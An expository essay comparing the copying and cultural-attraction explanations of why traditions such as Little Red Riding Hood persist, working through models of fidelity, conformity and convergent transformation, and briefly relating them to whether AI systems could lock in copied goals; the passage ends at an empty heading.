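# Faithful copying and cultural attraction: two explanations of lasting traditions, and what they imply for copied AI goals

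## Two explanations of why traditions last

Cultural evolution is the study of how beliefs, stories, techniques and customs spread, persist and change as people learn them from one another. Researchers in the field agree that many traditions last for centuries even though people seldom reproduce exactly what they hear or see, but they disagree about why. One school holds that people copy each other well enough for traditions to last, and choose what and whom to copy in ways that make up for the errors. Another holds that people reconstruct what they receive and tend to arrive at the same forms.

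The tale of Little Red Riding Hood is a good place to see the problem. In the eleventh century a priest in Liège wrote a Latin poem, supposedly from a local folktale, in which a girl in a red baptism tunic wanders into the woods and meets a wolf. The wolf takes her to its lair, and she escapes by taming the cubs. In Charles Perrault's French version of 1697 the girl visits her grandmother's house, where a wolf disguised as the old woman eats her. In the Brothers Grimm's nineteenth-century German text she comes out of the wolf's belly alive. Villagers in France, Austria and northern Italy told the story differently again. Their heroine often has no red hood, and she gets away by asking to go outside to the toilet, cutting the rope that the wolf has tied to her ankle, and fastening the end to a tree. (Collectors wrote these village tellings down long after Perrault, so they are uncertain evidence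 of what people told before him.)

In *The Phylogeny of Little Red Riding Hood*, the anthropologist Jamshid Tehrani (2013) tested whether the versions of this tale are one story. Some folklorists have doubted this, on the grounds that oral tales are too fluid to sort by descent. Tehrani took 58 versions of this and similar tales from 33 populations and coded each on 72 plot variables, such as the species of the villain and whether the victim escapes. He then applied the methods biologists use to reconstruct the family trees of species. The Liège poem, the village tellings, and the Perrault and Grimm versions fell into one family, separate from a related tale about a wolf and young goats. That family appeared in 87% of the trees from one method and 62% of the resampled trees from another. The branching inside the family was much less certain.

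So versions of the tale have stayed similar enough for a statistical method to detect that they belong together, even as the ending, setting and costume changed. We can't tell from the trees how the tellers managed this. People who repeated what they had heard with few errors could have produced such a family of tales, and so could people who rebuilt the story at each telling but kept arriving at similar plots.

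### Chains of minds and words

Little Red Riding Hood is a *trait*: a belief, value, practice, story, word or technique that passes between people or systems. *Transmission* is any process by which one individual's trait causes another to have a similar one. In *Understanding Cultural Fidelity*, the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau (2019) divides an episode of transmission into two steps. First, a grandmother who knows the story produces something that others can perceive, in this case speech. Then her grandchild forms an idea of the story from that speech, and can later tell it to someone else.

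The French anthropologist Dan Sperber (2001), in *Conceptual tools for a natural science of society and culture*, describes the two kinds of representation that alternate in such a chain. A *mental representation* is an idea in someone's head, and a *public representation* is the speech, text, act or object that expresses it. Physically, the first consists of patterns in the brain and the second of sounds, marks, movements or materials, but people identify both by their content. Someone can talk about the tale of Goldilocks without caring whether it is written down, spoken aloud or held in a child's memory. Only public representations pass between people, so the listener has to form the mental one herself.

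A tradition consists of many of these transmission chains, which cross and branch through a group. It has *population-level stability* if the trait's distribution in the group persists, even if individual acts of transmission are inaccurate. For example, a village can keep its version of a tale even though no two villagers tell it the same way.

Suppose that each generation had a 95% chance of keeping a given detail of the story, and that lost details were never restored. About 26 generations separate the Liège poem from Perrault, so the detail would have had roughly a one in four chance of surviving along a single chain of transmission. A plot that needed five such details would almost certainly not have survived. Since the story did survive, either people transmit traits more accurately than that, or something repairs the losses.

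### The two schools

Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman's *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981) and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) founded the approach to cultural evolution that Acerbi and Mesoudi call standard in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (2015). The idea that culture evolves was much older (Darwin had drawn on the family trees that linguists were making for languages), but these researchers expressed it mathematically. They adapted the models geneticists use to follow the frequency of gene variants over generations, and applied them to traits that people learn from parents, other elders and peers. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich later became one of the school's main authors.

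On their account, traditions last mainly through *copying*, which is transmission that preserves the source's form, so that any departure from it is an error. The copying has to be good but need not be perfect, because learners' choices also help traditions last. *Selection* is change that occurs because learners take up some variants, or learn from some people, more often than others. *Conformist bias* is a tendency to adopt the more common variant more often than its frequency alone would predict, which makes stray versions less likely to spread. Acerbi and Mesoudi's example is the naming of a baby. Parents choose from names already in circulation and mostly leave the chosen name unchanged, so whether a name lasts depends on how many parents pick it. Similarly, listeners to the folktale would retell the version that most people tell, or the one they heard from the best storyteller, and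 most slips would not spread beyond the people who made them.

Sperber came to the question from anthropology and psychology. He called his programme an "epidemiology of representations" in his Malinowski Memorial Lecture of 1984, and developed it in the book *Explaining Culture* (1996). Epidemiologists explain an epidemic by what happens inside patients and between them, and he wanted to explain culture in the same way. He thought the psychological half of that work had been neglected. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby similarly complained that researchers who defined cultural transmission as imitation had skipped the mental mechanisms behind it. As *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* (2024) records, Sperber traced his interest in the field to a paper of theirs that a journal editor asked him to review in the mid-1980s. Scott Atran and Pascal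 Boyer worked along the same lines, and Nicolas Claidière and Olivier Morin later joined them.

On this second account, traditions last largely through *reconstruction*, in which the receiver builds a new version from the evidence she receives and what she already knows or expects. Changes are frequent but tend toward certain forms, which Sperber called *attractors*, and these keep the tradition stable. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. A student who only copied would write down the error and pass it on to anyone copying her notes. A real student usually writes the correct spelling without thinking, because she knows the word, and this change preserves the standard spelling. Likewise, a teller who has forgotten the middle of Little Red Riding Hood will fill it in, and if most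 tellers fill it in much the same way, the story survives.

### Two caricatures

Each school has sometimes argued against a position that the other does not hold. For example, critics sometimes wrongly claim that Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's theory requires *replicators*, discrete units of culture that people duplicate as faithfully as cells duplicate genes. That idea comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who named such units memes. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, point out that 19 of the 38 models in the 1985 book treat traits as continuous quantities and allow any amount of error in transmission. In one of Boyd and Richerson's models, a learner observes other people's behaviour and estimates the cultural variant behind it. This separation between what she sees and what she concludes is close to Sperber's distinction between public and mental representations.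 Henrich and Boyd also use a formal model to argue that a group can keep a trait stable even if its members copy very inaccurately.

Sperber accepts that people copy, although a caricature of his view has him denying it. In *An Epidemiology of Representations* (2005), he grants that preservation supplies part of culture's stability, and denies only that human minds contain a replication mechanism strong enough to sustain culture by itself. Claidière and colleagues write that there is "no doubt" that imitation-based copying occurs. They note that a child who wants to tie her own shoes does best to imitate an adult closely, whereas an experienced cook will adjust a new recipe to his taste from the start. *Defining and explaining culture* (Sperber and Claidière, 2006) describes a range from exact copying, as when someone correctly remembers a phone number, to complete forgetting. Most learning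 falls in between and involves both preserving and building. Sperber and Claidière add that much of the disagreement with Richerson and Boyd was only apparent, and that Sperber's own earlier misreadings deserve a good part of the blame.

Acerbi and Mesoudi think very little disagreement remains beyond a difference of focus. They observe that the 1985 book already included "guided variation", change that learners themselves introduce in a consistent direction, and that this looks identical to attraction in the narrow sense. Morin (2016) is less conciliatory in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, holding that transmission depends chiefly on abilities such as argument, communication and selective trust, whose function need not be faithful reproduction.

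Acerbi and Mesoudi are probably right that one set of models can include both copying and reconstruction. Their relative importance still matters because it affects what should happen when the learners change. To the extent that copying keeps a trait stable, an arbitrary form can last as long as people keep copying it, whatever they find natural or memorable. Reconstruction keeps a trait stable when minds and surroundings favour its form, so to the extent that a tradition depends on reconstruction, a population with different expectations would probably turn it into something else.

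### Faithful at what level?

Both schools talk about *fidelity*, but Charbonneau complains that the usual definitions are circular. The biologist Kevin Laland equates fidelity with how accurately individuals pass on what they have learned, without explaining how accuracy differs from fidelity. Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich define transmission fidelity as the fidelity with which individuals can copy ideas, beliefs and techniques. Neither definition would help two researchers settle a disagreement about whether a particular retelling was faithful.

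Measuring the similarity of source and result does not settle the matter either, because any two things are alike and different in countless ways. Charbonneau imagines two people cracking nuts with rocks. Both may face north and use equally dry rocks, but one may sit while the other stands, and the rocks may differ in weight and colour. Somebody has to decide which of these features count. Comparing the two people's mental representations directly might help, but nobody can do that, so researchers compare public displays and choose the features that bear on their question.

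Whether a story counts as faithfully copied depends on the level of detail at which it is described, as Perrault's and the Grimms' versions of "Little Red Riding Hood" show. Described as the story of a girl whom a wolf deceives by posing as her grandmother, the two are the same. If single plot elements are compared, they agree on the disguise and differ on the rescue. If words are compared, the French and German texts have almost nothing in common. A researcher could therefore correctly call the transmission from Perrault to the Grimms faithful, partly faithful or not faithful at all.

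Charbonneau and Bourrat (2021), in *Fidelity and the grain problem in cultural evolution*, illustrate this with hypothetical learners whose versions of a trait form a bell curve around the version they learned from. The learners' behavior stays the same, but the probability that a randomly chosen learner matches the source depends on how finely an observer classifies the versions. The probability is 0.33 with five narrow classes, 0.68 with three broader ones, and 0.95 if the observer records only whether the trait is present.

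The two philosophers conclude that fidelity, as researchers now use the term, describes something that needs explaining and is not itself a cause. That seems too strong for a single, well-specified case. In an earlier paper, Charbonneau accepted that fidelity can help to explain why a particular tradition is stable, and mainly criticized sweeping claims, such as that human transmission in general is more faithful than that of other animals. Fidelity is how closely the outcome of transmission matches its source at a stated level of description, so a claim that leaves out the level is incomplete. Some of the disagreement over whether people copy stories or rebuild them comes from this omission, since a retelling that preserves the plot usually rebuilds the sentences.

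*Textual fidelity* here means sameness of the words or symbols, whether or not people understand them in the same way. Even a single word can be copied without its meaning. Claidière and colleagues note that a child learning "dog" can hear the sound and imitate it, but she cannot observe the meaning. She has to infer from seeing a terrier and hearing a few remarks that the word covers all dogs and no cats.

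### Lock-in

*Lock-in* concerns the future, and a tradition that has lasted a thousand years may not last another hundred. The definition used here comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, published by the research organisation Forethought. An important feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature would turn out in the long run, and if far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction would be one example. Another would be what the report calls global value lock-in, an event after which all powerful actors held values from a much smaller set than before and were very unlikely ever to adopt others.

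The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it raises the question of who would make the change. A society of beings designed to dislike a certain reform might be able to carry it out but never do so. They admit that their own definition fails to distinguish a rash commitment from the settled view of people who have thought for a long time and remain willing to change their minds.

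The dispute about traditions bears on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could lock in a set of goals. Forethought argues that people have always corrupted information when passing it down the generations, but that digital systems could store a detailed specification of goals and copy it without error for millions of years. If past values drifted mainly because of copying errors, error-free copying would prevent most of the drift. But if traditions depend on how each new receiver rebuilds them, a perfect copy would preserve the specification without determining how later systems interpret it.

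## How copying and conformity keep a trait stable

Copying errors can erode a tradition within a few generations or leave it almost untouched for millions of years, depending on how often they happen. Henrich and Boyd show this with a simple equation from genetics. Suppose the people of a village tell a folktale in which a girl either escapes (ending A) or is eaten by a wolf (ending B). A fraction q of the adults tell ending A. Each child learns the tale from one randomly chosen adult and, with probability u, mistakenly learns the other ending.

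The children who go on to tell ending A are those who heard it and learned it correctly, a fraction q(1 − u), plus those who heard B and got it wrong, a fraction (1 − q)u. Adding these gives the frequency of A in the new generation:

q′ = (1 − 2u)q + u

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q′ − ½ = (1 − 2u)(q − ½), so the distance from an even split shrinks to 1 − 2u times its previous size each generation. The two endings are equally easy to learn. The more common one declines only because more children hear it, so more of them get it wrong.

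For genes, the error rate u is about 0.000001. At that rate, a population takes about 347,000 generations to move halfway to an even split, or more than eight million years for humans. Henrich and Boyd set u at 0.2 to represent the view of Sperber and others that people often misread each other. A frequency of 0.80 then falls to 0.68 after one generation, 0.61 after two, and 0.50 after ten. An error rate of 0.2 is high, since a child who ignored the adults and guessed would be wrong only half the time. It is the same as 60% of children learning perfectly and 40% guessing.

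Low error also lets weak selection make a trait nearly universal. Suppose children are 1% more likely to learn from an adult who tells ending A than from one who tells ending B. If u is 0.000001, A eventually settles at about 99.99% of the population. If u is 0.2, it settles at about 50.4%, because errors undo nearly all of the advantage in each generation. Similarly, when people accurately copy a slightly better way of making an arrow, almost everyone ends up with the improvement and someone can then add another to it, whereas inaccurate copying loses most of the benefit before the next improvement comes along.

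### Is there a fidelity threshold?

Researchers call this build-up of improvements *cumulative culture*, and many think it requires some minimum level of copying fidelity. The basic reason, according to Montrey and Shultz (2020) in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, is that the more knowledge a group has accumulated, the more its members have to rediscover when transmission fails. A group that forgets how to use a sharp stone can soon work it out again, but it couldn't reinvent open-heart surgery so quickly.

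*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) presents the best-known model of a fidelity threshold. Its simulation tracks which traits a group has, but not who has them. The group starts with two of ten possible basic traits and goes through 5,000 events. In each event, the group invents a basic trait, combines two existing traits, modifies one or loses one. A lower rate of loss represents higher fidelity, because earlier work had found that a trait's expected lifetime rises exponentially with the accuracy of transmission. Complex culture appeared only when losses made up half of the events or fewer, and it increased sharply when losses fell from 50% to 40%. The loss rate explained 75% of the variation in how cumulative the cultures were. The rate of combination explained 30%, and the rate of new invention had no significant effect.

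The figure of one half reflects how the simulation is set up rather than a fact about people. Each event adds or removes a trait, so a group that loses traits in more than half of the events will tend to run out of them. A more informative result is that loss remained the most important factor when Lewis and Laland let the four rates vary independently.

In a 2018 simulation of brain evolution, *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 0.85, provided that social learning was already widespread. When the population began with individuals who mostly learned alone, which is more plausible, fidelity had to be close to 100%. These fidelity values can't be compared with Lewis and Laland's loss rate, which measures something different.

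We also don't know where real human practices fall on either scale. Lewis and Laland noted that there were no data on the fidelity of different ways of learning, or on typical fidelity in different species. Charbonneau found the same gap years later, pointing to a chart in which Laland ranks humans above other animals for fidelity without giving measured values. The models make it plausible that accuracy matters a great deal for cumulative culture, but they don't measure how accurately people copy. Accuracy probably also varies a lot by subject. Acerbi and Mesoudi, for instance, think it is much lower for oral stories than for first names.

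### Where accuracy comes from

Humans reduce copying errors in several ways. One is imitation, in which the learner reproduces someone's method. Researchers distinguish it from emulation, in which the learner tries to reproduce only the product and works out her own method. Imitation should preserve more than emulation, at least when a technique's steps are hard to guess from the finished object, though experiments have given mixed results.

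Teaching gives the learner help from someone who knows which details matter. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* argues that poor transmission limits how much a culture can hold, because each learner has to spend time and effort reinventing large parts of what she failed to pick up. A good teacher can also leave out unnecessary steps. In a 2023 model, *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, a teacher who demonstrates the shortest route to a goal conveys it accurately in less time than one who includes needless detours.

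The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that faithful copying is much more common than Sperber and his colleagues suppose. In *Enquire within* (2018), she complains that researchers tend to define replication by its accurate results, which makes it circular to say that replication is accurate. She proposes to define it by the mental process instead, so that learning is replication when it is quick and unintentional, and reconstruction when it is slow and deliberate. Her example of replication is a Latin grace she had heard many times at her college. When her turn came, she could recite it, although she knows no Latin and had never tried to learn the grace. By contrast, she expects she would fail if she tried to copy a tennis professional's serve by describing it to herself in words.

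Heyes suggests that someone who understood the Latin grace would be more likely to change it, for instance by correcting a word that seemed wrong. Not understanding a text can therefore help people copy its words accurately, but a person who recites the grace without understanding it passes on only the sounds. *Replication and emergence in cultural transmission* (2019) similarly distinguishes actions, which people replicate, from the ideas behind them, which stay stable only to the extent that learners encounter similar actions in similar surroundings.

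For a tradition to last, people must also retain what they learned until they pass it on. Heyes distinguishes *one-shot fidelity*, the accuracy with which a novice first acquires a trait from an expert, from *recurrent fidelity*, which is whether she keeps it unchanged until someone learns it from her. The error rate u in Henrich and Boyd's equation has to cover failures of both kinds. Suppose that 5% of children learn the wrong ending to a tale, and that 15% of people later switch to the other ending before telling the tale to their own children. The combined error rate is then 18.5%, mostly because of the later switching.

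Heyes thinks that people maintain recurrent fidelity partly by following rules. She learned from her mother that women born on one side of the River Medway in Kent decorate their apple pies with pastry leaves of oak, ash and elm. She has put all three leaves on every apple pie she has made, so she has never found out whether another design would be quicker to make or look better. If she had experimented as a child, her mother or grandmother would have stopped her, because the rule made any other decoration a mistake. Rules about whom to copy can also help. A novice who follows the rule "copy the boat-builder with the largest fleet" has good reason to copy every detail of the boats, since they probably float well even if she can't tell why. Heyes admits that this account of recurrent fidelity is a guess, because as far as she knows nobody has studied the mental processes involved.

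### How conformity corrects errors

Suppose, though, that people do misread each other one time in five. Henrich and Boyd argue that a tradition can still survive if learners observe several people and copy the majority. In their model, a learner observes n people, each of whom holds variant A or variant B. She infers each person's variant, with probability u of getting it wrong, and then adopts the variant that seems more common.

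Take a population in which everyone holds A, with n = 10 and u = 0.2. Each person the learner observes has an 80% chance of looking to her like a holder of A. She will end up with B only if she misreads at least six of the ten, or misreads exactly five and then loses a coin toss. The probability of this is about 0.02, a tenth of the error rate for a single observation. (Engineers protect stored data in a similar way, by keeping several copies and taking a majority vote.)

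If 80% of the population hold A at the start, A rises to 87% after one generation, 93% after two and 96% after three, and settles at about 97%. Without conformity, the same error rate reduced A from 80% to 61% in two generations. If A starts at 20%, it falls to about 3% and stays there. The model's two stable equilibria are therefore at about 97% and 3%, and an even split is an unstable equilibrium. Misreading still shrinks any small lead to 0.6 of its size, but following the majority of ten multiplies a small lead by about 2.5. Together they make a small lead grow, at first by a factor of about 1.5 per generation, until one variant is so common that errors and conformity balance.

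Conformity keeps a trait stable only if learners observe enough people. At an error rate of 0.2, three people are too few. The majority rule multiplies a small lead by 1.5, but errors then multiply it by 0.6, so the lead shrinks to 0.9 of its original size and the population drifts back to an even split. Five people are just enough. At an error rate of 0.3, even ten people fall slightly short, and in Henrich and Boyd's example for that rate, learners observe twenty.

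In the model, conformity preserves whichever variant is already common, even if another is better, easier to remember or more natural. Two villages in the same valley could end the same story differently for centuries merely because they started with different majorities. The copying account can therefore explain why arbitrary and harmful customs persist. The model also supports part of Morin's case, since a tradition can survive in it without faithful imitation.

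### Do people conform in this way?

In the technical sense, a conformist favours the majority disproportionately. In an example from *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space* (2022), 75% of people braid their hair, and a conformist braids hers with a probability higher than 0.75. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (2024) gives a formula for how much higher. If a fraction x of people hold trait A, a learner adopts it with probability xᶠ / (xᶠ + (1 − x)ᶠ). When f is 1, the learner copies at random. When f is 2, 69% of learners adopt a trait that 60% of people hold.

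If learners make no errors, even very weak conformity, with f at 1.1, will eventually spread the more common trait to the whole population. When learners make errors at rate u, a small lead grows only if f × (1 − 2u) is greater than 1. With f at 1.1, the error rate must therefore be below about 4.5%, and with an error rate of 20%, f must be above 1.67. Showing that people conform a little is not enough to show that conformity can sustain a badly copied tradition, because that depends on how strong the conformity is.

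Solomon Asch's experiments don't settle this. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had unanimously given the wrong answer. Over a third of the participants went along with the actors at least some of the time, whereas people answering alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. This shows that groups influence judgment, but because the actors were unanimous, even someone who copied one of them at random would always have given the wrong answer. The participants gave it less often because they could also see the lines.

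In *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016) tested for conformity in the technical sense and found that it was stronger when people had more options to choose from and when transmission was more accurate. The second result poses a difficulty for Henrich and Boyd's argument, because it suggests that people conform least when errors are common, which is when conformity would be most needed to keep a tradition stable.

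Uniform behavior in a group isn't good evidence of conformity either. Dubois (2026), in *The illusion of conformity*, simulated groups of animals that adjusted how much they explored by trial and error, without copying one another. In about 95% of cases, group members ended up behaving alike, and in 28% they settled close to the group's original average, which an observer could easily mistake for conformity. The animals became alike because predators were more likely to attack one that stood out. People can also suffer for standing out, so a village might keep a custom for that reason, even if nobody there is biased toward copying the majority.

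Most traits also have more than two variants. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* (2022) analyzes a population in which each learner observes three people and conforms. The variant that is most common at the start takes over, even if less than half the population held it. Other traits, such as political opinions, vary along a spectrum. In older models of these traits, conformists move toward the average, so two camps at opposite ends would meet in the middle and the differences within the group would disappear. In *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026) instead let people move toward clusters of common opinions. Their model fits data on human decisions better than averaging does under many conditions, and it often produces faster shifts toward the ends of the spectrum.

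### Copying the successful

A population that only conformed would never take up anything new. In Henrich and Boyd's account, improvements spread because people prefer to learn from those who are skilled, successful or respected, a tendency they call *prestige bias*. There is good evidence for this bias in children. *Cultural Evolution* (Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2015) reviews experiments in which young children learned the names and uses of objects from the more competent of two adults. They did so even when that adult was a stranger and the other was a teacher they knew from preschool, and the preference was still present a week later.

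Henrich and Boyd add prestige bias to the conformity model by supposing that people with variant A are twice as successful as people with B, and that learners observe people in proportion to their success. Variant A then spreads despite the errors and the conformity. But the advantage has to be large. With ten people observed and an error rate of 0.2, a new variant that is twice as successful will spread, but one that is only 10% more successful will remain stuck at about 3%. Conformity therefore keeps out modest improvements as well as errors. Henrich and Boyd concede that selection on culture has to be about as strong as the other forces in the model, but argue that it probably is, since innovations often spread within decades.

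They also have a model for skills that vary by degree, such as making canoes. N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Their results are typically worse than the original by an amount α, but they also scatter, by an amount that depends on β, so a few learners happen to do better than the person they copied. Nobody reproduces the original exactly. The average skill changes in each round by

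−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The first term is the skill lost through poor copying. The second is the gain from having many different attempts and copying the best of them. Skill improves if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), where e is about 2.718. If the typical loss is five times the scatter, a group needs at least 84 learners to make progress. If it is ten times the scatter, the group needs more than 12,000.

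Random error helps here because it occasionally produces an improvement that others can copy. Population size matters too. Henrich has used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their technology over the last 8,000 years, after the number of people who could learn from one another suddenly fell. But the model applies only if learners can tell who is best. Hunters can compare how much game they bring home, and Chudek and colleagues describe a young hunter who averages the arrow lengths of the three most successful hunters he knows. Folktale endings and most moral values have no comparable test. Henrich and Boyd themselves doubt that some religious beliefs improve this way, since people may distort them heavily and in much the same way.

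### When errors lean the same way

The conformity model assumes that learners' mistakes are independent, and that they mistake A for B as often as B for A. Suppose instead that they mistake A for B 40% of the time and never mistake B for A. The average error rate over the two variants is still 0.2, and learners still observe ten people and follow the majority. But if everyone starts with A, its share falls to 73% after one generation, then to 36% and 3%, before A practically disappears. Conformity slows the loss at first, but speeds it up once more than half of the people seem to learners to hold B.

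A slight bias in learners' errors does less damage. If learners mistake A for B 20% of the time and never the reverse, A will hold steady at about 97%. But if the bias is strong enough that a majority for A often looks like a majority for B, observing more people only makes learners more certain of the wrong answer. Errors that learners share cause a similar problem, even if they are rare. If the meaning of a word in the tale has changed, every child may misunderstand it in the same way, and asking ten storytellers will help no more than asking one.

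*Culture without copying or selection* (2021) points out that researchers usually model fidelity as a fixed property of a way of learning, although it can depend on what people are learning. People may copy a familiar form very accurately and an unfamiliar one badly, with most of their errors making it more familiar.

In Montrey and Shultz's model, a low-fidelity learner's estimate is a weighted average of what she sees other people have made and what she already expected. Suppose a group makes spears two metres long, and novices would guess a length of one and a half metres. Each novice looks at eight spears and gives her own guess the weight of two more. The next generation's spears will average 1.9 metres, and after ten generations the average will be about 1.55 metres. If each novice looked at 98 spears instead, the change would be slower, but half of the extra length would still be gone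 after 34 generations. Eventually the spears reach the length that novices would have guessed anyway, and the average then stops changing, however poorly the novices copy.

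## How reconstruction toward attractors keeps a trait stable

In Montrey and Shultz's example, the spears stopped getting shorter once they reached the length novices would have guessed anyway. Sperber and his colleagues think many traditions are already close to such a point, so the changes people make mostly return a tradition to its existing form.

### One step of transmission

Sperber divides the transmission of a story into steps. A child hears it, understands it, remembers it and later retells it, and she can alter it at each step. She may hear that the wolf put on the grandmother's nightcap and picture a whole costume. Years later she may remember that there was a disguise but forget the cap, and give the wolf a shawl instead.

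Even understanding what someone says takes some reconstruction, because speakers never put everything they mean into words. Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson treat words as evidence of what the speaker means. The listener works out the rest from the situation, the conversation so far and what they both already know. Like a cook adapting a new recipe, the listener usually isn't trying to make an exact copy.

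Most stories do not survive retelling, because the alterations add up. In one of Sperber's examples, Carol tells Bob how she made a fuss at the supermarket, and Bob tells Ted that Carol made a fool of herself there. Ted mixes this up with a story about Carol at the library and tells the result to Alice. She doesn't believe him, and remembers only that he accused women of behaving absurdly in department stores. Although Carol's story is lost, Bob and Ted each moved it closer to a cliché that Alice already knew, rather than altering it at random. Their changes helped to keep that cliché in circulation.

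### Why versions converge

Researchers call change that tends in a particular direction *convergent transformation*. Claidière and colleagues illustrate it with the word "red". Red has no sharp boundary with orange or pink, but every speaker regards some shade as the best example. A child learning the word settles near a shade that her colour vision makes stand out, rather than simply adopting the first shade someone calls red or averaging all the shades she has heard called red. She does so even if the adults around her point to slightly different shades. Other children have much the same colour vision, so they settle on nearly the same shade.

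Suppose that each child ends up halfway between her teacher's best example of red and the shade that stands out most, give or take a small random error. If the first teacher's red is far from that salient shade, half of the distance disappears in each generation, and only about 3% of it is left after five. The pull toward the salient shade also limits the effect of the random errors. The typical distance from that shade levels off at about 1.2 times the size of a typical error, however long the chain is. If 100 learners in a chain only copied their teachers, with the same random error, the shade would typically end up ten times the size of a typical error away from where it started.

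Someone who saw only the later part of this chain might well conclude that the children were copying accurately. Sperber (1996), in *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture*, says that changes near an attractor tend to be small and to cancel out, so the result looks like replication. He treats true replication as the limiting case in which the change is zero.

Conformity also corrects errors, but it requires learners to observe several people, and it protects whichever variant is already common. Convergent transformation works even if each child has a single teacher, but it protects only particular forms. Claidière and colleagues contrast "red", which human colour vision singles out, with "crimson" and "indigo", which it does not. People's ideas of crimson and indigo vary more, both within a language and between languages. A familiar object, such as indigo-dyed cloth, sometimes keeps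 the meaning of "indigo" steady.

### Factors of attraction

A *factor of attraction* is a psychological or environmental cause that makes reconstructions converge. Colour vision is a psychological factor, and the dyed cloth is an environmental one. Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz (2018), in *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, complain that other researchers often overlook environmental factors. They also distinguish factors by how widely they apply. Among psychological factors, nearly everyone prefers a face that looks straight at them, but only the members of a football team share knowledge of the team's weaknesses. Among environmental factors, the length of the day affects people everywhere, but the plants near a village affect mainly that village's medicine.

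In some cases a trait stays stable mainly because of the environment. A footpath stays in place because people walk where the grass is already worn, and it lasts as long as walking wears down the plants faster than they grow back. The entry on cultural attraction in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of dry stone walls, which people build without mortar in many parts of the world. Every stone poses a slightly different problem, so an apprentice can't learn the craft by imitation and instruction alone. Gravity and the shapes of the stones limit what will stay up, which helps explain why the technique is so widespread and stable.

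Traditions can also support each other. In some societies, shamanism gives people a reason to take hallucinogenic plants and a favourable interpretation of the experience, and they see the hallucinations as proof of the shaman's powers.

Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, adds motives as a separate kind of factor. His example, taken from Morin, is the Manchu haircut, a braid behind a shaved head that the Qing dynasty forced its subjects to wear on pain of death. If factors of attraction include both colour vision and the threat of execution, they include almost any cause of cultural change. Calling something a factor of attraction is therefore informative only if the researcher also explains how it alters the versions people produce.

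Attractors can move when the factors behind them change. When Sperber did fieldwork among the Dorzé of southern Ethiopia around 1970, they nearly always blamed misfortune on a broken taboo. Diviners read the entrails of sacrificed animals to find out which one, and had reason to prefer diagnoses their clients would accept. After the revolution of 1974, people often denounced these diviners, who were mostly senior men, as "bourgeois", and the taboos about seniority as reactionary. Clients became less willing to accept diagnoses involving seniority. Another group of diviners, the seers, came to blame other taboos more often, and also sorcery. People had not learned to blame sorcery from the revolutionaries, who condemned belief in it as firmly as belief in taboos.

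### The causal matrix

Claidière and colleagues put these ideas into a simple mathematical form, the *evolutionary causal matrix*. It is a table of how many new items of each type one existing item brings about, on average, in the next time step. Their main example is the word "data", which English speakers borrowed from Latin. Some people pronounce it "dar-ta", which is closer to the Latin, and others "day-ta", which fits English sound patterns better. The authors imagine a community with these values:

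| | New "dar-ta" | New "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

Each pronunciation produces five more of its own kind. But people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta", and the reverse seldom happens.

Suppose 999 of the first 1,000 utterances are "dar-ta". Those 1,000 utterances lead to about 4,995 new utterances of "dar-ta" and 4,001 of "day-ta", so the share of "dar-ta" falls from 99.9% to 56% in one step. It falls to 22% after five steps and 16% after ten, then settles at about 14%, with "day-ta" at 86%.

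The shares stop changing when both pronunciations grow at the same rate. If there are r utterances of "day-ta" for every "dar-ta", then "dar-ta" grows by a factor of 5 + 0.1r in each step, and "day-ta" by a factor of 5 + 4/r. These are equal when

r² = 4/0.1 = 40

which makes r about 6.3, or 86% against 14%.

The two fives cancel out, so replacing each with 50 would leave the final shares the same. Speakers would then preserve the pronunciation they heard far more often than they changed it, and the community would take about 100 steps, rather than ten, to bring "dar-ta" down to 16%. Better copying slows the change here without affecting where it ends, as long as people copy both forms equally well. The starting point doesn't affect the final shares either, so a community in which everyone said "day-ta" would also move to 14% "dar-ta". In Henrich and Boyd's conformity model, by contrast,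 the initial majority decided the outcome.

Other values in the matrix produce other kinds of change. If the numbers off the diagonal are close to zero, almost every item produces only its own kind, and the type that reproduces fastest takes over. This is ordinary selection, which Claidière and colleagues regard as a special case of attraction. If each type slightly reduces the number of the other, the more common one drives the other out, much as it does under conformity.

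The types can also be mental and public representations. In a folktale example, each person who knows a tale tells it to six listeners on average, and a listener has to hear it five times to remember it properly. Each person who knows the tale therefore produces an average of 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 others who know it, and the tale spreads. With four listeners per teller, the figure would be 0.8, and the tale would die out.

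All the numbers in the matrix are made up, and the paper calls it a rudimentary sketch of a model. It shows what happens if people's changes tend in one direction, but the modeller has to assume that tendency.

### Where a long chain of learners ends up

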